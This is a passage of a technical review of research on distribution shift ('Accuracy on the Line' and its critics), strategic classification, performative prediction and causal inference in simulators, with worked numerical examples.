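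$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With 100,000 features, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, the distance is below 0.005 on the probit scale with 95% probability.

If the slope is 0.7, a model with 90% ID accuracy, which has a probit of 1.282, has a predicted OOD probit of 0.7 × 1.282 = 0.897, or an accuracy of about 81.5%. At 95% ID accuracy, the predicted OOD accuracy is about 87.5%. The five-point increase in ID accuracy therefore corresponds to a six-point increase in predicted OOD accuracy, which is still lower than ID accuracy.

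The theorem covers only linear classifiers on idealised data, but in simulations nearest-neighbour models followed the same line.

The theory also suggests when a line should break down. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so adding independent random noise to every pixel changes the data's covariance (how the pixels vary together). For CIFAR-10 images with this noise, $R^2$ was 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the images, it rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters for noise, but the theory does not explain why other changes to the images, such as artificial fog, gave nearly perfect lines.

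### The conjecture and the advice

Miller and colleagues conjecture that for certain shifts, including those to ImageNet-V2 and the later satellite images, a line on probit axes predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. The conjecture covers models trained only on ID data by *empirical risk minimisation*, the standard method of reducing the average error on the training examples. They regard their experiments as evidence for the conjecture but not proof.

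Miller and colleagues' practical advice depends on the line holding for the shifts that matter to the user. If it does, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for new data. The line also gives a baseline for judging claims of robustness, since a new training method may raise OOD accuracy only by raising ID accuracy. They recommend plotting the new model against standard ones and checking whether it lies above the standard models' line. Taori and others had earlier named the OOD accuracy beyond what the line predicts *effective robustness*. If the line has slope 0.7 and no offset on probit-scaled axes, a model with 90% ID accuracy and 85% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of about 3.5 points.

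Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. A two-class model on that line might have accuracies of 95% in distribution and 87.5% out of distribution (OOD). Replacing half of its answers with coin flips lowers these to about 72.5% and 68.8%. The line predicts only 66.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 72.5% in-distribution accuracy, so the model gains about 2.5 points of effective robustness even though both accuracies fell. Miller and colleagues point out this trick and ask researchers to report both accuracies.

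"Accuracy on the Line" also says that in-distribution accuracy should not be the only goal. Some distribution shifts show no linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Where there is a trend, better pretraining data can sometimes lift models above it, and new methods might do so too.

Miller had already worked on one such method. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision* (2020), Yu Sun, Miller and colleagues trained a network both to classify images and to predict how far an image had been rotated. The rotation task needs no human labels, so the network can be trained further on each test image before classifying it, which adjusts the layers that both tasks share. This improved accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but required extra computation for every prediction. The conjecture does not rule out such gains, because it covers only models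 that learn from ID data alone.

### Checking for a line without labels

Checking whether accuracy follows a line under a new shift normally requires labeled data from that shift, which a developer could use to measure OOD accuracy directly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed how to check without labels, by measuring how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. Agreement followed a line where accuracy did, usually with nearly the same slope and offset, and followed no clear line where accuracy didn't, as on Camelyon17.

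A developer can therefore fit the agreement line on unlabelled data and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives an OOD accuracy of about 68.7% and the agreement line gives about 70.7%, so the estimate would be two points too high. Baek and colleagues report average errors of 2 points or less on datasets where agreement follows a line. The slopes of the two lines matched only for neural networks, although the accuracy line also holds for older methods.

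### When better models do worse

A stronger objection is that ID and OOD accuracy can move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, ID accuracy tended to rise slightly while OOD accuracy fell. The pattern was clearer when they trained classifiers in sets of 24 and pushed each to rely on different features. Using ordinary training methods, they also found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets.

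Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because they sampled too narrow a range of models. The pattern disappeared when Teney's team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. They also criticise the suggestion in *Accuracy on the Line* that developers could focus on a single metric, because anyone who keeps only the models with the best ID accuracy will miss those that do better out of distribution.

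This is a fair criticism of the advice if people apply it without checking for a linear trend. It weakens the original findings less, because Miller and colleagues had made the advice conditional and had already named Camelyon17 as an exception. Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot easily estimate how common inverse patterns are.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found that training models until they fit wrong labels perfectly is one cause of a negative correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They used a version of the satellite dataset in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the right answer, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive for models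 trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker for models trained on noisy labels without fitting them perfectly. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues' theory differs from the Gaussian theorem in one important assumption, the direction of the shift. In the theorem the direction is random, so the shift hardly affects any particular classifier. Sanyal and colleagues assume a shift that pushes against the weights the classifier has put on irrelevant features, and a classifier that memorises noise puts weight on many of them. The practical risk depends on how noisy the labels are. A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, and in their other image experiment the correlation stayed positive when label noise was low.

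### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Some critics accept that the line exists but dispute what it means. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that helps a model on its training data and fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to spot collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube as treatment, and the model learned to detect the tube. Such a model could miss untreated patients.

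In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a line is not evidence that such shortcuts are rarely a problem. If models often rely on shortcuts, better ID accuracy should sometimes mean worse OOD accuracy, but only when the shift exposes that reliance. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift does this, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined still had a line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts, and recommend using datasets without a line.

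This is convincing for that purpose, but it does not show which kind of shift a deployed model is more likely to encounter. A developer who cares about next year's satellite images has good reason to use a benchmark of later satellite images, whether or not the models' results fall on a line. A collection of datasets chosen because they lack a line would also exaggerate how often the line fails.

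A line can also hide failures within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took several hundred to several thousand models, recorded which OOD examples each one got right, and searched for groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 OOD images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In PACS, a dataset of objects in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images.

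A search for bad subsets tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the correlations on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone did not explain the effect. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall. The effect therefore seems real, although its size varies greatly between datasets.

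Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, went further in Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but the percentages describe subsets where the correlation was −0.3 or lower, and a correlation of −0.3 is too weak to imply that the best model on average is the worst on those subsets.

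### Tables and language models

Most of this evidence comes from images. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) tested tabular data, using the income data that Ding, Miller and others had released to replace UCI Adult. They described each person in a sentence, used a language model to turn it into a vector, and trained classifiers on the vectors. Many of the classifiers collapsed, giving everyone the same prediction. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people in the class it predicts, so all the classifiers that collapse the same way land on one point in the plot. Mattioli and colleagues found that this can produce a high $R^2$ even when there is no useful relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, so researchers also need to look at the plot and at what the models predict.

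*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers newer models that are trained on many tables in advance. Every model did worse OOD than ID on all three datasets. The drop was largest for predicting lead exposure in children from different social and economic backgrounds, and smallest for predicting voting in new places. These results are consistent with a line below the diagonal, but three datasets and a few models are too few to establish one.

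For language models, the closest parallel is in Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who credit *Accuracy on the Line* as an inspiration. They compared *losses*, which measure how little probability a model gives to the correct text, across more than 6,000 saved copies of models. If $L_x$ and $L_y$ are a model's losses on two datasets, they found that

$$L_y \approx K(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

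where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses the model could reach with its training data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved models to a clearly different curve. Changing the model's size or its optimiser settings made little or no difference, and neither did switching between two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on other tasks, whatever their design.

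This resembles the iWildCam result, where different pretraining data put models on a different line. The comparison is loose, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no matched ID and OOD test sets, and the models they trained themselves had about 420 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. A predictable loss also doesn't guarantee useful accuracy. On one set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve closely, but its answers were never more accurate than chance.

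## Theorems and simulations about people who respond to predictions

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose credit score is above a cutoff. An applicant just below it can open a few extra credit lines, which may raise the score without making repayment more likely. The applicant will do this if the loan is worth more than the trouble. The shifts in "Accuracy on the Line" would have happened whichever model people used, but here the bank's rule changes the data. Miller's two papers on strategic classification study responses like this one.

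### What a stricter cutoff costs qualified people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, give an applicant who changes features from $x$ to $x'$ a payoff of

$$f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it does not, and $c$ is the cost of the change as a fraction of what the loan is worth. A rejected applicant therefore changes features whenever approval would cost no more than 1. The change affects only appearances, so people who would have defaulted still default.

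Earlier research had looked for classifiers that stay accurate when people behave like this, and the usual answer was a stricter rule. Milli and colleagues asked what the stricter rule costs people who deserve approval. They define the *social burden* as the lowest cost of getting approved, averaged over everyone who would repay:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; \text{repays}\right].$$

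Suppose the bank estimates each applicant's probability of repaying. If nobody gamed the estimate, the most accurate rule would be to approve everyone at 0.5 or above. But suppose applicants can raise their estimate, and each increase of 0.1 costs them half the value of the loan. They can afford an increase of up to 0.2, so everyone from 0.3 upwards gets a loan. If the bank moves the cutoff to 0.7, only people who started at 0.5 or more can afford to reach it, so the bank approves exactly the people it wanted. But an applicant at 0.6, who used to pay nothing, must now spend half the value of the loan to get it.

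Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Whenever a different cutoff makes the bank more accurate than the 0.5 cutoff does, the social burden is higher. The proof assumes that applicants' costs rise with their apparent probability of repaying, and that looking worse is free. Applicants then always aim for the acceptable features that are easiest to reach, so any classifier works like a cutoff, and a higher cutoff is never easier to reach. The mathematics is simple, and the main contribution is to count a burden that earlier work had left out. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a cutoff between the two extremes, depending on who bears the burden. A disaster relief agency, for example, has limited supplies to protect from false claims, but a strict cutoff would burden the people most in need.

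The burden can also fall unequally. If two groups have the same features but changing them costs the second group $\kappa$ times as much, the second group's burden is $\kappa$ times the first's, so the gap between them grows as the cutoff rises. Under a mild condition on costs, the gap also grows with the cutoff when both groups face the same costs but qualified people in one group look less qualified than those in the other.

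Milli and colleagues found the second pattern in 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best rates. With a fixed cost per point, the gap in social burden between the groups widened as the cutoff rose, and widened faster when points cost more or when they cost Black borrowers more than white borrowers. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed the costs and did not observe applicants changing their scores, so the case study supports the direction of the effect but does not establish its size.

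### Gaming and improvement

Some changes do make people better qualified, and a decision maker may want to encourage those changes. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) use causal graphs to distinguish improvement from gaming. An arrow in these graphs means that one variable directly affects the variable it points to.

Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more in order to get hired also improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but their extra contributions are gaming if skilled engineers simply tend to contribute more. The arrow runs from contributions to skill in the first case and from skill to contributions in the second. Records of past applicants are generally not enough to determine which graph is right, because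 both can fit the same data.

The improvement a classifier $f$ encourages is people's average skill after they respond to it minus their average skill before. It depends on how hard it is for people to change each feature, as well as on the graph. A company that looks only at a coding test, which reflects skill but does not create it, can still encourage improvement if studying makes it easier to raise the score.

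Now imagine a procedure that takes data and a cost function, and returns a classifier that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who had this procedure could find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, starting only from a list of which variables are directly connected. For each connected pair, A and B, the steps are:

1. Treat B as the quality to improve.
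2. Set the costs so that changing A is free and changing anything else costs more than a person could gain.
3. Run the procedure. If it returns a classifier, the arrow runs from A to B. If it reports failure, the arrow runs from B to A.

This works because the graphs have no loops. If B affects A, then A cannot affect B by any route, so no classifier can improve B by getting people to change A. If A affects B, a classifier can improve B by rewarding the right change in A. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average. This holds in a large class of models where random noise is added to each variable, but not in every model. For example, if B is A multiplied by a random number that averages zero, no change to A raises B on average.

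A matching result covers cost functions. Several papers, including *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, had assumed that the cost of a change rises with how much it improves a person's qualifications, and is zero if it does not improve them. To build such a function from data, a researcher must know which changes improve qualifications. If people can change only A, and the function assigns zero cost to every change, then A does not cause B. Miller was thus partly criticising an assumption in his own earlier work. The criticism applies only loosely to that paper, though, because it used a statistical association between features and repayment, which the later paper treats as cause and effect.

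Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results, since a company can always run experiments to find out what causes what. They conclude that incentive schemes designed without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed. The theorem is about a procedure that works for any graph and any costs, but a company that wants one good incentive for one job needs to know much less.

### Models that change their own data

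Strategic applicants are one case of a wider problem. A forecast that one candidate will win easily can keep voters at home, and a student who hears that failure is likely may stop studying. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced a general framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the data that arise once the model is in use, and $\ell(z; \theta)$ for the model's loss on an example $z$, then the *performative risk* is

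$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it helps to create. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one helps to create. Developers can reach a stable point by repeatedly deploying a model, collecting new data and retraining. Retraining then gives them the same model again, even if a very different one would have a lower performative risk.

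For example, suppose a music app decides how strongly to promote a song. Promotion at level $\theta$ costs $\theta^2/2$ and earns $\theta z$, where $z$ is listeners' interest, so the loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. Promotion also raises interest, which averages $1 + \varepsilon\theta$.

Retraining treats interest as fixed at its latest level, and the best $\theta$ for a fixed level of interest equals that level. Each round therefore replaces $\theta$ with $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. If $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and the app starts from 0, it moves to 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and settles at 4/3. The performative risk, however, is

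$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)\theta^2 - \theta,$$

which is −0.89 at 4/3 and reaches its minimum of −1 at $\theta = 2$. The retrained app promotes the song too little because it ignores the interest that promotion creates.

If $\varepsilon = 0.6$, retraining still converges, now to $\theta = 2.5$, where the risk is about −3.1. But the risk, $-0.1\theta^2 - \theta$, no longer has a minimum. It is −20 at $\theta = 10$ and keeps falling as $\theta$ grows. A real app would eventually run out of listeners, but retraining would have stopped long before that.

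Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, worked out when the performative risk is convex, which makes it easier for developers to minimise directly. Their result uses three quantities: $\gamma$, the least amount by which the loss curves as the parameters change; $\beta$, how fast the loss's slope in $\theta$ can change as the data change; and $\varepsilon$, how far the data can move for a given change in the model. Earlier work had shown that retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved that the performative risk is convex if $\varepsilon \le \gamma/2\beta$, half that limit, and a condition they call *mixture dominance* holds. Under this condition, if a developer deploys a blend of two models, any fixed model's average loss on the resulting data is no higher than on the same blend of the two models' data.

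In the music example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the limits are 0.5 for convexity and 1 for retraining. Between these limits, retraining can be harmful. For example, if interest averaged $\varepsilon\theta$ rather than $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, retraining would converge to $\theta = 0$, the point with the highest risk.

The limit is less strict for some *location-scale families*, where a change in the model shifts or stretches the data in proportion. If the loss also curves enough as the data change, the performative risk can be convex however strongly people react. One example is a forecast of an election margin, scored by squared error, that moves the result by an amount proportional to the model's parameters. The music app's data also shift in proportion, but its loss is linear in $z$, so the limit of 0.5 still applies.

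Miller and colleagues give a two-stage algorithm for families with only a shift, where $z = z_0 + \mu\theta$. In the first stage, the developer deploys many randomly chosen models and estimates $\mu$ from the data that each one produces. The developer then deploys the model with $\theta = 0$ to collect data without any performative effect. The second stage needs no more deployments. A computer shifts the collected data by the estimated $\mu\theta$ for each candidate $\theta$ and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss.

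If the model and the data both have about $d$ dimensions, the two-stage algorithm needs on the order of $d/\Delta$ samples to get within $\Delta$ of the lowest risk. General-purpose methods, which try models and observe the loss, need about $d^2/\Delta^2$. On simulated loan applicants with weak reactions, the two-stage algorithm needed a few thousand samples, while a general-purpose method had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants shifted their features by exactly $\varepsilon\theta$, so the algorithm's main assumption was true by design. To use the algorithm, a real bank would have to make loans under randomly chosen rules for a while, which it may be unwilling to do.

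### How people actually respond

The most common objection to this research is that real people do not know the rule exactly or respond to it perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that applicants who knew the rule and responded perfectly would either stay where they are or move exactly to the cutoff. Scores should then pile up at the cutoff, with a gap just below it. The credit data that Milli and colleagues used show neither pattern at 620, a common cutoff on the original scale, although lenders may also have used other cutoffs and other information.

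School exams in New York did show a jump at the pass mark while teachers could adjust their own students' scores, but the jump disappeared after a grading reform. Teachers had known the rule and had much more control over the result than students did. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid people if it predicted that they had high incomes. Even participants who saw the exact formula responded very unevenly, and those who did not see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

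In a simple model with one feature, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if even a tiny share of people never respond, there is no stable cutoff, and retraining swings between two values. They also show that, among a broad class of assumptions about how people respond, assuming perfect responses leads the bank to the strictest cutoff and so the highest social burden. They propose assuming instead that people respond perfectly to a version of the rule with small random errors, which restores stable points and gives a more lenient cutoff.

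Miller's results differ in how much they depend on people responding optimally. Milli and colleagues doubted that people do, and they defined social burden as the cost of reaching the cutoff, whether or not anyone incurs it. A stricter cutoff therefore raises the burden however people respond, but whether it also makes the bank more accurate depends on their responses. *Outside the Echo Chamber* places its conditions on the population's data rather than on individual behaviour, so it can allow for irrational people if their combined response is regular enough.

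In experiments reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, especially when there were more features or very unequal weights. The paper shows that such mistakes can hurt the institution as well as help it. They make people worse at gaming, but they can also lead qualified people to give up or fall short while unqualified people overshoot and get in.

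In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) add that people fear losses more than they value equal gains, judge outcomes against personal reference points and misjudge probabilities. A bank that ignores this may defend itself against gaming that never happens. In the earlier loan example, the 0.7 cutoff would reject an applicant at 0.6 who decides not to game, although the bank wants to lend to that person. The bank may also defend itself too little, if applicants game more than it expected. The theorems show that both failures occur when enough people behave in these ways, but they don't establish how common either failure is.

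People may also respond badly because the institution tells them only part of the rule. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) give an example from car insurance in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*. Suppose an insurer's explanation implies that fitting a $120 tracking device will cut a driver's premium by $200. If the real cut is $80, the driver loses $40 by following the explanation. Vo and colleagues show that simplified descriptions of a model can mislead people in this way whenever they overstate the gain, and that popular explanation tools do not rule this out. They recommend that the insurer suggest a specific change and state the exact premium that would follow, so that drivers can compare the saving with their own costs. This protects drivers who either take the suggestion or do nothing, as Vo and colleagues assume they will, but not drivers who try something else.

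### Testing causal methods in simulated worlds

If good incentives depend on causal inference, it matters how reliable causal inference is. Researchers can rarely check, because they can't see what would have happened to the same person or country under a different policy. In a computer simulation, they can try both policies. WhyNot, the package from Miller's dissertation, lets them do this with nine simulators, most of which are models that other researchers built for fields such as ecology, epidemiology and economics.

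One experiment tests causal inference methods on World3, a model from the early 1970s of the world's population, industry, farmland and pollution. The methods had to estimate how a policy that halved the rate of pollution in 1970 would affect the world's population in 2050. Miller ran the simulator many times from random starting conditions. The tenth of runs with the most pollution in 1970 had a 90% chance of getting the policy, and the rest had a 10% chance. Runs with the policy were therefore more polluted to begin with, so simply comparing them with the other runs would be misleading. Each method had to correct for this using the state of the simulated world in 1970, and Miller compared its estimate with the true effect.

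With enough data, the best methods, which combine many decision trees, were off by about 1%, while linear regression was off by about 10%. But in a simulator of the US opioid epidemic, linear regression did as well with 100 runs as the tree-based methods did with 10,000. Miller then hid some of the World3 variables from the methods, choosing those whose absence most hurt linear regression. Hiding as few as five made all the estimates much worse.

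Randomly assigning the policy solves that problem but leaves others. In a simulated uprising, Miller made a random half of the agents more afraid of risk. Agents were more likely to rebel when their neighbours did, so the treatment also affected agents who had not received it. Every method became less accurate as the agents became more crowded.

Miller uses the simulators to reproduce the difficulties of causal inference, such as hidden variables and effects that spread between people. He does not present them as realistic, and notes that other researchers have widely challenged World3. A simulation can show that a method fails under known conditions, but not whether a real study meets those conditions. It also cannot show whether the study is more like World3, where the tree-based methods did best, or the opioid model, where linear regression needed far less data.
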